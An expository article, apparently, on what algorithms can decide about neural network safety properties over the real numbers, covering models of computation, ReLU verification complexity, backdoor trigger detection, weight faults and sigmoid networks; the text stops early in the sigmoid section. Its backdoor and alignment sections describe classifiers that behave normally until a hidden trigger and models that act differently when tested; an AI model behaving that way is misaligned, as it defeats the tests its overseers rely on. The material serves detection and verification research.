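# What algorithms can and cannot verify about the safety of neural networks over the real numbers

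## Neural networks, safety properties and four models of computation

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science concerned with proving how a trained network behaves on every input in some set. The set might contain every image within a small distance of a given photograph, or every reading a sensor might return between two limits. Such sets are usually infinite or very large, so testing can only sample them, whereas a proof can cover every input. Programs that search for such proofs exist and often succeed. Whether any program could always determine if a property holds is a question for computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do. The answer depends on the network, the property, and how a computer is assumed to represent real numbers, for which mathematicians use several incompatible conventions.

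### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feedforward network is a formula that turns one list of numbers into another. In the notation of Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, layer ℓ has a matrix A_ℓ of weights and a vector b_ℓ of biases, and maps its input z to T_ℓ(z) = A_ℓ z + b_ℓ. Between layers a fixed function σ, the activation, acts on each number separately. A network with L layers therefore computes

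f(x) = T_L(σ(T_{L−1}( … σ(T_1(x)) … ))).

The most common activation in the verification literature is ReLU, max(0, x), which makes f piecewise linear. Older networks often use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^-x), or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, both of which involve the exponential function. Training determines the weights and biases, which are fixed constants during verification.

A safety property has the form "for every x in X, f(x) meets P", where X is a set of inputs and P is a condition on outputs. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has one input, two hidden units and one output. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate. The property "for every x between 0 and 2, f(x) lies between 0 and 1" therefore holds. It fails if the interval is extended to 3, and x = 3 is a counterexample because f(3) = −1. In local robustness, the property researchers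 study most, X contains every input within a given distance of a reference input, and P requires that they all get the same class.

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a network and a property and answers "holds", "fails" or "unknown". It is sound if it answers "holds" only when the property does hold, and complete if it always ends with "holds" or "fails". Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. A useful verifier is both sound and complete, and it backs each "fails" with a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network.

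The algorithm may also never stop. Crook, Morgan and colleagues build this possibility into their definitions in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*. One of their verification tasks returns 1 if a classifier gives label n throughout a region, returns 0 if it gives some other label anywhere in the region, and otherwise returns nothing. This is worse for a user than a printed "unknown", because a user who is still waiting can't tell whether the algorithm will ever answer.

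### What it means for a problem to be undecidable

The standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which works on finite strings of symbols and has no limit on time or memory. A problem is decidable if some Turing machine halts with the right answer on every instance. The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

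Suppose a program H could always correctly answer whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use H to write a program D that takes a program's code, loops forever if H answers that the program halts on its own code, and stops if H answers that it doesn't. Run on its own code, D halts exactly when H answers that it won't, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist. *Computability of Julia sets* gives the argument in this form, and *Computability in Harmonic Analysis* (2020) credits the theorem to Alan Turing. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) explains that Turing's 1936 paper actually concerned a closely related problem, whether a program keeps printing binary digits forever or prints only finitely many.

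Although the halting problem is undecidable, it is semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" instance but may run for ever on a "no" instance. The algorithm simply runs the program and reports "yes" if it stops. The opposite problem, whether a program runs for ever, is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could decide the halting problem by running both procedures side by side and waiting for one to finish.

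Undecidability concerns an infinite family of instances. Any single instance has a correct algorithm, since either "print yes" or "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. An undecidability theorem about networks therefore shows that no single verifier works for the whole family, but it does not establish how hard a particular network is to check.

Undecidability also differs from slowness, because a faster computer or a better search can reduce running time but cannot make an undecidable problem decidable. A problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length. It is in co-NP if every "no" instance has such a proof, and in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory. All three classes contain only decidable problems.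 For example, the search for a counterexample in a ReLU network with rational weights is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and as hard as anything in NP. The best known algorithms for the hardest problems in these classes can take exponential time, which may be impractical for a large network.

### Four ways to hold a number

The simplest convention is a Turing machine that works on rational numbers. It stores a fraction as a sign and two whole numbers, so addition, multiplication, division and comparison reduce to exact integer arithmetic. The whole numbers may grow without limit. The machine cannot store √2, π, or the value of a sigmoid at any rational point other than 0, because e^x is irrational at those points.

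Computable analysis allows irrational numbers, but only through approximations. Around 1912, Émile Borel called a real number computable if one can obtain, for any n, a rational that differs from it by at most 1/n. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) traces the theory from there. Turing's 1936 definition instead required a program that produces the number's digits, which makes addition difficult. If two numbers begin 0.333… and 0.666…, their sum is close to 1, but a machine that reads them digit by digit cannot print the first digit of the sum until it has determined whether a carry will ever occur. That question is equivalent to the halting problem, according to *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, and Turing corrected the definition in a later note. The two definitions give the same set of computable real numbers, but they differ in what a program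 can do with a number it is given, which is the difference that matters for a verifier.

The modern description of a real number x is a procedure that returns, for each n, a rational q_n with |x − q_n| ≤ 2^-n. The error bound is essential because a computable sequence of rationals can converge to a number that is not computable. Ernst Specker constructed a bounded, increasing sequence of this kind in 1949. No algorithm can find, for every n, a term of his sequence within 2^-n of the limit.

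A machine computes a function f in this model by turning approximations of x into approximations of f(x). Braverman and Cook, in *Computing over the Reals*, give the example of e^x for x between −1 and 1. To get within 2^-n of the value, for n at least 4, the machine requests a rational q within 2^-(n+4) of x, adds up the first n + 1 terms of the series 1 + q + q²/2 + q³/6 + …, and rounds the sum. Omitting the remaining terms contributes an error below 2^-(n+1). The inexact input and the rounding contribute less than 2^-(n+2) each, so the total error is below 2^-n. Eleven terms and an input within 2^-14 of x are enough for an accuracy of about one in a thousand. ReLU is easier to compute, since max(0, q) is at least as close to max(0, x) as q is to x.

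Numerical analysts seldom think in these terms. When they study Newton's method, they treat x as a single object, whatever its digits, and count arithmetic operations. In 1989 Blum, Shub and Smale's *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers* formalized this approach in a model now called the BSS machine. It is a flow chart with registers that hold real numbers. Computation nodes apply polynomials, or quotients of polynomials, to the registers, and branch nodes choose between two paths according to whether a given polynomial is negative. Every step is exact and counts the same for every real number. Blum's *Computing over the Reals*, which predates Braverman and Cook's article of the same main title, defends the design by arguing that a theory of 0s and 1s is an inadequate foundation for modern scientific computation.

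Exact storage is a strong assumption. A BSS machine may contain a real constant, and Blum and colleagues use one to decide any set S of positive whole numbers. The n-th binary digit of the constant is 1 if n belongs to S and 0 if not, so the machine only has to extract that digit. If all programs are numbered and S contains the numbers of those that halt, the machine solves the halting problem. Nobody could build this machine, because writing in the constant would require knowing all the answers beforehand. Whether a decidability result for BSS machines carries over to digital computers can therefore depend on the constants the machine contains. If they are all rational, the same algorithm also runs on an ordinary Turing machine for every rational input; otherwise, the result may have no digital counterpart.

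Actual chips use finite-width arithmetic, in which every number occupies a set number of bits. A fixed-point format in base b with k places, for example, contains only multiples of b^-k, and the number of bits also limits their size. The chip rounds each result that falls between two representable numbers, so it computes a slightly different function from the formula for f. The set of possible inputs is finite, so an algorithm can run the network on each one and check the output against P. Every safety property of a feedforward network is therefore decidable, at least when a machine can check P. Boche and colleagues likewise find that the obstacles they prove for classification and training over the reals do not arise in the quantized versions of those problems, which use discrete values. But checking every input can take far too long. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, at 8 bits a pixel,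 can take 2^6272 different values, which is too many for any computer to enumerate.

### A number that separates the models

For a program P with a fixed input, let x_P be the real number 2^-t if P halts at step t, and 0 if P never halts.

A short algorithm approximates this number to within 2^-n by running P for n steps. If P halts at some step t ≤ n, the algorithm returns 2^-t, which is exact. Otherwise it returns 0, and the error is below 2^-n because x_P is either 0 or 2^-t for some t > n. The same algorithm works for every P, so every x_P is a computable real number in the same sense as π.

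But x_P equals 0 exactly when P runs forever. No Turing machine can test every such number for zero, given a procedure for approximating it, because that machine would solve the halting problem. Avigad and Brattka credit the general theorem, that equality of computable reals is undecidable, to H. Gordon Rice in the 1950s, and trace the observation behind it to Borel. Inequality is semi-decidable, because if two numbers differ, sufficiently precise approximations will show it. Rice also showed that a machine can always determine which of two numbers is larger if they differ.

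The same problem can arise in a neural network. Let f(x) = 0·x + x_P be a single-layer network with weight 0 and bias x_P, and consider the property that f(x) ≤ 0 for every x between 0 and 1. This property holds if and only if P never halts. A verifier that works from approximations of the bias will eventually detect a failure, but it can never confirm that the property holds, because every approximation of a zero bias is also compatible with a bias slightly above zero.

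A BSS machine with x_P in a register can test whether x_P is zero with one branch node. A Turing machine can also do this if it is given x_P as an exact rational, since x_P is either 0 or a power of one half. But neither a Turing machine nor a BSS machine with rational constants can compute x_P when given only P. The BSS machine's test is fast because its input already contains the answer, at infinite precision. Finite-width arithmetic also gives an immediate answer, but the number it tests may differ from x_P. If P halts at step 200 and the format keeps 64 binary places, the stored value is 0, and the test wrongly reports that x_P is zero.

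### Why approximation forces continuity

The failure of the zero test is one case of a general theorem, stated by Braverman and Cook, that every function computable from approximations is continuous. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* derives the undecidability of equality directly from this theorem.

The proof relies mainly on the fact that a computation ends. Suppose a machine computes f and is asked for f(x) with an error below 2^-n. It prints an answer y after finitely many steps, having read only finitely many rational approximations of x. If x′ is close enough to x, the same rationals are valid approximations of x′, and the machine prints the same y when given them. So f(x) and f(x′) are both within 2^-n of y, and within 2·2^-n of each other. Since n was arbitrary, small changes in x produce small changes in f(x), so f is continuous.

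The simplest example of a function that is not computable is the step function that is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. An algorithm can compute it away from 0, but the precision required in x grows without limit as x approaches 0. At 0 itself, no finite precision is enough, even if the answer may be off by one third. Rounding has the same problem because it jumps at the midpoint between two representable numbers, and Boche and colleagues prove that the map from real numbers to their quantized values is not computable. An algorithm can avoid this problem if it may return either neighbour near a midpoint, but its output then depends on which approximations it receives.

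A computable classifier must also be continuous, and a continuous function on a connected space (one that does not fall into separate pieces) cannot jump from one label to another. A computable classifier that labels every point of the plane must therefore give them all the same label. To avoid this, Crook and colleagues let a classifier return no answer at some points. In their example, a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, gives a different label on each side and none on the boundary.

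The theorem also applies to verifiers. Fix an architecture, an input set X and a condition P, and regard a verifier as a function from the network's weights and biases to the two values "holds" and "fails". If the verifier receives the weights and biases as approximations and always answers correctly, this function is continuous. It must then be constant, because the space of all weights and biases is connected and the function takes at most two values. So if some networks of the architecture have the property and others lack it, no algorithm decides the property in this model. A verifier must leave some cases open at the border between the two kinds of network.

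### What exact real numbers cannot compute

The BSS machine is still not stronger in every respect. Along any one path through its flow chart from input to output, the branches amount to a finite list of polynomial inequalities in the input, and the operations combine into a single quotient of polynomials. Blum and colleagues conclude that a BSS machine computes a piecewise rational function, with one piece for each path.

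A BSS machine therefore cannot compute e^x exactly for every real x. Suppose it could. The machine has only countably many finite paths, and the inputs that follow any one path form a finite collection of intervals and isolated points. Countably many points cannot fill the real line, so at least one path covers a whole interval. On that interval e^x would equal a quotient of polynomials, which is impossible on any interval. *Towards a theory of infinite time Blum Shub Smale machines* removes this obstacle only by letting the machine run for infinitely many steps and take limits. In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) add trigonometric functions, logarithms and roots to the functions the standard machine cannot compute.

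A BSS machine can run a ReLU network exactly, with one branch for each unit, but it can only approximate a sigmoid or tanh network. It can do so to any desired accuracy by adding up enough terms of a series. Braverman and Cook consider changing the definition of BSS computability so that such approximations count, but warn that finding a good general definition is not straightforward.

Braverman and Cook also object more broadly that proofs of BSS undecidability have little bearing on what practical software can do. The graph of y = e^x is undecidable on a BSS machine, and so is the Koch snowflake, a fractal curve that is easy to draw with a computer. Braverman and Cook regard computation by approximation as the most accurate abstraction of scientific computing. Their view is right for functions of physical quantities, which reach a computer only as measurements. But the weights of a trained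 network stored in a file are finite strings of bits, hence exact rational numbers, so a computer can do zero tests on them exactly. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok treat the BSS machine as an idealised analog computer but doubt that anyone can build one, since noise in a physical process would spoil the exact arithmetic.

| Model | What it stores | Exact operations | Can it test equality? | Device it idealises |
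|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine on exact rationals | Fractions of any length | +, −, ×, ÷ and comparison | Yes | A digital computer with unlimited memory and exact-fraction software |
| Turing machine on approximated reals (computable analysis) | Procedures that return a rational within 2^-n, for any n | None on the real numbers themselves; all arithmetic on the rational approximations | No; it can confirm only that two numbers differ | A digital computer that can always obtain more precise data |
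| BSS machine on exact reals | Whole real numbers | +, −, ×, ÷ and comparison | Yes, in one step | An analog computer without noise, which nobody has built |
| Finite-width arithmetic | Bit patterns of a set length | Comparison; arithmetic only when the result fits the format | Yes, between stored values | The processors on which networks run |

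## ReLU networks with rational weights

A safety property of a ReLU network with rational weights is decidable if linear inequalities describe both the input set and the condition on the outputs. So a verifier can be both sound and complete, even though the inputs range over infinitely many real numbers.

Many properties of practical interest have this linear form. For example, X may be a box, in which each coordinate lies between two rational limits, and P may require that one output never exceeds another. Local robustness also has this form if "distance" means the largest change in any coordinate. X is then a box around the reference input, and P requires the output for that input's class to be at least as large as every other output.

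### One linear program per activation pattern

A ReLU unit that receives a number z is active and returns z if z ≥ 0, and is inactive and returns 0 if z ≤ 0. An activation pattern lists whether each unit in the network is active or inactive. A network with n units has 2^n conceivable patterns.

Once a verifier fixes a pattern, it can replace each active unit by the identity and each inactive unit by the constant 0. Only additions and multiplications by constants remain, so the network becomes f(x) = Cx + d for some matrix C and vector d. This formula is correct only for inputs that produce the pattern. Each unit's input z is also a linear expression in x, so the conditions z ≥ 0 for active units and z ≤ 0 for inactive units are linear inequalities in x. The inputs that satisfy them form a region with flat sides. At most 2^n such regions therefore cover the input space, and the network computes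 one linear formula on each.

Suppose P requires some linear expression in the outputs to be at most b. For each pattern, the verifier maximises that expression over the part of X where the pattern occurs. This is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Exact algorithms find the maximum, or determine that the region is empty or that the expression is unbounded. If the expression never exceeds b for any pattern, the property holds. Otherwise it fails, and solving the linear program gives an input that violates it. If P contains several inequalities, the verifier checks each one this way.

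The verifier always returns an answer because it solves finitely many linear programs, each in finitely many steps. It needs only rational numbers, since a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution has a rational solution. So if any real input violates the property, some rational input does too.

The earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), has four patterns. With X the interval from 0 to 2, they are:

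| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Inputs with this pattern | f(x) on these inputs | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 1, at x = 1 |
| active | active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x | 1, at x = 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | active | none, since x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 conflict | – | – |

The output is at most 1 in every pattern, so f(x) ≤ 1 holds on the whole interval. The stricter property f(x) ≤ 0.9 fails. The first row gives the counterexample x = 1, where f(1) = 1 − 2·0 = 1, and every x strictly between 0.9 and 1.1 is also a counterexample. Tests at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 would miss all of them, because the largest output at those six points is 0.8.

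### Why the search for a violation is in NP

The number of patterns doubles with every unit, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units and so about 2 × 10^90 conceivable patterns. Their verifier, also named Reluplex, proved several properties of these networks without checking every pattern. In an appendix, they claimed that deciding whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given region is NP-complete. If the region contains the unsafe outputs, this is the search for a violation.

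Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP by using a violating input as the short proof, since running the network checks it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. A short proof must have length at most polynomial in the length of the instance, but a real number can have any number of digits, or infinitely many. Katz and colleagues gave no reason why a violating input with few digits should exist.

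Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the proof. It needs only one bit per unit, and fixing it leaves a single linear program, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Their approach also fixes the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, so a short violating input exists after all. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives a version for strict inequalities, in which the proof also specifies the output condition that fails.

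The pattern argument shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU units. If the number of units is bounded by a constant, so is the number of patterns, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

The property that no violation exists is in co-NP. A violation has a short proof, but no form of proof is short for every safe network unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A "fails" answer can therefore always be checked quickly, but the evidence for a "holds" answer may be as long as the search that produced it.

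### The reduction from 3SAT

An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Because 3SAT is NP-complete, translating its instances into networks in polynomial time proves that searching for a violation is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

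The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with literals a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The output adds up the clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true. Sälzer and Lange illustrate this with the formula

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

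The assignment A = 0, B = 1, C = 0, D = 1 makes all three clauses 1, and the output is 3.

But the inputs of a network are real numbers, and the translation can fail when they are fractions. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. Katz and colleagues added a unit to each input, meant to exclude values far from 0 and 1. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and a constraint requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = ½ the result is 0, which satisfies the constraint. Sälzer and Lange replace the unit with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is the distance of x from ½, minus ½. This is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero completes the reduction.

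Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and one output, and with only three different weights, one positive, one negative and zero. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives another proof for two-layer networks, based on a problem about cutting weighted graphs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and no layer wider than three units. The input's base-4 digits encode an entire truth assignment. These digits must all be 1 or 3, but a further construction removes this restriction.

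Exact verification of ReLU networks can remain hard after small random changes to their weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, even after Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias and the result is rounded, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The noise is applied to networks built to be hard, so the result leaves open whether training tends to produce hard networks, though the ACAS Xu networks were manageable to verify.

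### Properties as sentences of real addition

Some properties don't have the form "for every x in X, f(x) meets P." A user may also want to compare two runs of the same network, or ask whether a single trigger works on every image. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies such questions with a single tool from logic.

The tool is real addition, a formal language for statements about real numbers. Its formulas combine linear equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and its quantifiers are "for every real number" and "there is a real number". A formula may multiply a variable by a rational constant, but never by another variable. One ReLU unit becomes a short formula, since y = ReLU(z) means

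(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

The formula for a network is the conjunction of the formulas for its units, and its length is proportional to the size of the network. The property f(x) ≤ 1 from the example becomes "for every x, u and v, if 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(x − 1), then u − 2v ≤ 1".

Any such sentence is decidable, whatever quantifiers it contains. Bollig (2026) proves this in *Verification of Neural Networks* using Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read infinite strings. Here the strings are the digits of real numbers. An automaton can check an addition digit by digit while storing only the carry. Automata can be combined to express "and", "or" and "not", and an automaton that guesses the digits of a number expresses "there is". An algorithm then checks whether the final automaton accepts any string.

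How hard a sentence is to decide depends on how often its quantifiers alternate. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes with NP and co-NP on the first level. A typical second-level question is whether there is a short string a such that every short string b passes some quick test, and each further alternation raises the level by one. All levels lie within PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect each to be harder than the one below, though nobody has proved it. Eduardo Sontag showed in 1985 that deciding sentences of real addition with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k. Wurm points out that the pattern-guessing argument is the case k = 1. To find an upper bound for a new property, it is enough to write it as such a sentence and count the blocks.

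Wurm's definitions include the following, each for a ReLU network with rational weights and a set of allowed inputs.

| Property | It holds if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Any two inputs with the same public coordinates give the same output, whatever their secret coordinates | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | Raising one chosen coordinate never lowers any output | co-NP-complete |
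| Counterfactual fairness | Switching a protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the predicted class | co-NP-complete |
| Inversion (the opposite of inversion resistance) | Any two inputs whose outputs lie in a given region are within distance δ of each other | co-NP-complete |
| Presence of a backdoor trigger | Some filling of a fixed patch of coordinates, with values from a finite alphabet, makes the network choose a given class for every allowed input | Complete for the second level |

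The first four properties use only "for every", over one or two inputs, so a violation consists of one or two inputs and a pattern. The example network is not monotone, since f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0. To prove hardness, Wurm builds from each 3SAT formula a network g that is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and otherwise takes both the values 0 and 1. If every input is secret, non-interference means that the network is constant, so g satisfies it exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For monotonicity, the network ReLU(g(z) − t), with an extra input t between 0 and 1, falls as t rises exactly where g is positive, so it is monotone exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

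These results also show that an existing verifier can check non-interference by running on two copies of the network that share their public inputs. Wurm warns that exact non-interference is too strict for trained networks, because any slight correlation between the secret and the training data will break it. The paper's replacement compares the sets of outputs that two groups of inputs can produce, which requires a second quantifier. A simpler alternative is to let the outputs of two inputs with the same public part differ by at most δ in each coordinate. This condition is still linear and needs only "for every", so it remains in co-NP.

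Counterfactual fairness in this form is a narrow test because only the protected coordinate changes. A network that does not use that coordinate will pass, even if it predicts the same attribute from a postcode.

Inversion resistance concerns privacy, specifically whether someone who sees the output can work out the input. In the example network, if f(x) is between 0.9 and 1, then x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the observer knows x to within 0.2. If f(x) is between 0 and 0.1, then x lies within 0.1 of either 0 or 2. The largest distance between two candidates is now 2, so the network counts as resistant, even though the observer has narrowed x down to two short intervals. Wurm also cautions that a network can be resistant in this sense and still leak private information on the inputs that occur in practice.

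### Backdoor triggers

A backdoored image classifier works normally until a small patch appears in some part of the picture, and then always chooses the attacker's class. The detection problem is to decide whether some patch makes the network choose this class for every image. An algorithm can guess the patch and use a verifier to check that it works on every image, which places the problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. To prove the lower bound, Wurm encodes one group of variables in the patch and another in the rest of the image.

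Because trigger detection is complete for the second level of the hierarchy, no scanner can always detect triggers with polynomially many calls to a complete verifier, unless all levels from the second upwards coincide. Wurm calls detection provably harder than robustness certification on this basis, though the proof depends on the unproved assumption that these levels do not all coincide. A better verifier will not remove the difficulty of searching over patches.

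Many detection methods search over real-valued patches so that gradients can guide the search. Wurm shows that such a search can report a trigger in a network that has none in the permitted alphabet. In the networks from the hardness proof, an input of 1 makes a variable true and 0 makes it false, but ½ makes both the variable and its negation false. The clause "u or not u" is true for either permitted value, but a patch with u = ½ makes it false. Wurm suggests that this may explain the false triggers such methods find in practice, but the example is a constructed network, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens in trained ones. It is not known whether the real-valued problem is as hard as the discrete one.

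The definition also differs from what a user may mean by a backdoor. It requires a trigger to produce the same class on every allowed input, so it excludes one that works on 99% of images. It also includes a patch that covers most of the picture with a real stop sign, even if nobody planted a backdoor.

### Unknown weights and Tarski's theorem

In all of these questions the weights are constants. But memory faults, imprecise components in analog chips, and deliberate tampering can make the weights differ from the intended ones. We can then ask whether any set of weights close to the intended ones would let an allowed input produce an unsafe output. In this question the weights are variables too, so a unit computes w·x instead of, say, 0.7·x, and real addition cannot express the product of two variables.

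A network can encode far more when variable weights are multiplied together. Consider a network with no ReLU whose input is always 1 and whose two layers both multiply by the same weight w, so that its output is w². If w can be any value between 1 and 2, and the unsafe output is exactly 2, only the fault w = √2 produces it. So a network can have an irrational violation but no rational one, which is impossible when the weights are fixed rational numbers.

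The right setting for such questions is the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to this one in polynomial time. Wurm proves that the fault question is complete for ∃ℝ, even for networks whose units all compute the identity. If the weights of such a network are fixed, all the standard verification problems can be solved in polynomial time.

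The proof uses the known result that constraints of the forms a + b = c and a·b = 1 can encode any problem in ∃ℝ. Each variable becomes an uncertain weight on a connection from an input that always equals 1, so the value of the receiving unit is the value of the variable. Linear conditions on the outputs express the sums. To express a·b = 1, the network multiplies the unit that carries a by a second uncertain weight, and the output conditions require this weight to equal b and the product to equal 1. The second weight appears on two connections, as weights in convolutional networks often do. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the tolerances shrink in inverse proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights. Wurm leaves open what happens if every weight appears only once, or if only one weight is faulty.

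Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, had found the same complexity for training, which also treats the weights as unknowns. The fault result shows that products of weights and signals are enough for this complexity, even without optimisation or the activation function.

∃ℝ-complete problems are still decidable, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2022) states the general result that the theory of the reals is decidable. This theory consists of all true sentences built from addition, multiplication, comparison and any quantifiers over real numbers. The standard method is to remove the quantifiers one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, which doesn't mention x. Tarski showed that an algorithm can find such a replacement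 for every quantifier. Once no quantifiers are left, the sentence only compares known numbers.

The method works because a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many real roots, and its sign stays the same between them. An algorithm can therefore determine the sign on the whole line by checking the roots and one point in each gap. A problem can be easier over the real numbers than over the integers, which have no such structure. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution.

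The theorem also covers properties that mix existential and universal quantifiers over weights and inputs, such as whether some small change to its weights would repair a network that failed verification. It covers local robustness in Euclidean distance too, where the input set is a ball whose boundary is defined by a quadratic equation.

Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, place ∃ℝ between NP and PSPACE and report that little more is known about its position. Most researchers expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP, and *Why ReLU?* (2026) gives as one reason that a real solution need not have a short rational description. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, no polynomial-size translation can turn the fault question into the kind of linear problem that current complete verifiers solve.

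This applies to weights that vary continuously, as in analog hardware. Wurm also mentions flipped bits in digital memory as a motivation, but a flipped bit can only change a weight to one of finitely many stored values. An algorithm can guess these values, treat them as constants and then guess an activation pattern, so the search for a harmful bit flip is still in NP.

### Which alignment concerns these properties cover

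Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Backdoor detection is the closest to this aim, since a model that behaves well until it receives a cue would pass ordinary tests. Non-interference is also relevant when a few input coordinates reveal whether the network is being tested, because a verifier can treat them as secret and prove that they don't affect the output. For a language model, however, the signs of a test are spread over the whole text, so no fixed set of coordinates contains them. Faults in the weights matter mainly for security against tampering, while monotonicity and fairness matter mainly for regulating credit or insurance.

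A sentence of real addition can also include the values of hidden units, so an algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network always refuses a request when some weighted sum of those values exceeds a threshold. No verifier can determine whether that sum indicates, say, an intention to deceive, because that depends on what the numbers mean.

Ordinary outputs are also hard to specify formally. Bollig observes that nobody can write down which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. Honesty, harm and the user's intention are even harder to define. The properties above also describe only single passes through a fixed network, so they leave out plans with many steps and consequences outside the computer. Decidability helps only after someone has expressed a concern as inequalities, which nobody has done for most alignment concerns.

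### Exact real weights

A BSS machine can also decide the linear properties of ReLU networks, even with arbitrary real weights. It goes through the activation patterns and solves the linear program for each one by the simplex method, which needs only arithmetic and comparisons. The algorithm uses only rational constants, so a Turing machine can also run it when the weights are rational.

Real weights do change how one measures running time. The polynomial time bound for linear programs depends on the number of digits in the coefficients, and a real number may have infinitely many. But the argument that Sälzer and Lange had to repair is correct as it stands for BSS machines. Schaefer and colleagues describe a version of NP for these machines in which every real number has length one, so a violating input is always a short proof, which the machine checks by running the network.

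Tarski's procedure also uses only arithmetic and comparisons, so a BSS machine can decide the questions about faulty weights even if the intended weights are real. A Turing machine can do the same when every weight is algebraic, meaning a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. For example, it can store √2 as the positive solution of w² = 2 and add this condition to the sentence.

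If a verifier can only approximate the weights, the continuity theorem applies, so no algorithm can decide a property that some networks of the architecture have and others lack. In finite-width arithmetic, every such property is decidable. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that, for linear conditions, deciding whether a violation exists is still NP-complete.

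## Networks with sigmoid and tanh activations

Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every linear safety property of a sigmoid network with rational weights. The question is equivalent to one that Alfred Tarski asked about the exponential function by 1951, and a proof of a well-known conjecture in number theory would settle it. The difficulty arises only for properties that hold or fail with no margin, so a verifier can avoid it if it is allowed to err slightly on the side of caution.

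### How the exponential function enters the query

The method for ReLU networks replaces each unit with one of two linear formulas. A sigmoid unit, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^-x), curves almost everywhere, so no finite list of linear formulas describes it.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, use a toy network with three inputs and the output

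y = 4·σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)).

Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 3. A violation is then an allowed input with y > 3. The linear steps and the ReLU units translate into real addition as before. For a sigmoid unit with input b and output s, Isac and colleagues multiply out the fraction and write

(e^b + 1)·s = e^b.

A tanh unit with input b and output s becomes the equation (e^b + e^-b)·s = e^b − e^-b. The translated query therefore contains products of variables and the exponential function. Tarski's theorem on polynomial arithmetic covers the products but not the exponential function.

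### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski's exponential function problem is whether some algorithm can decide all the sentences that Tarski's theorem covers if they may also contain e^x. Such an algorithm would verify every sigmoid and tanh network, through the translation above.

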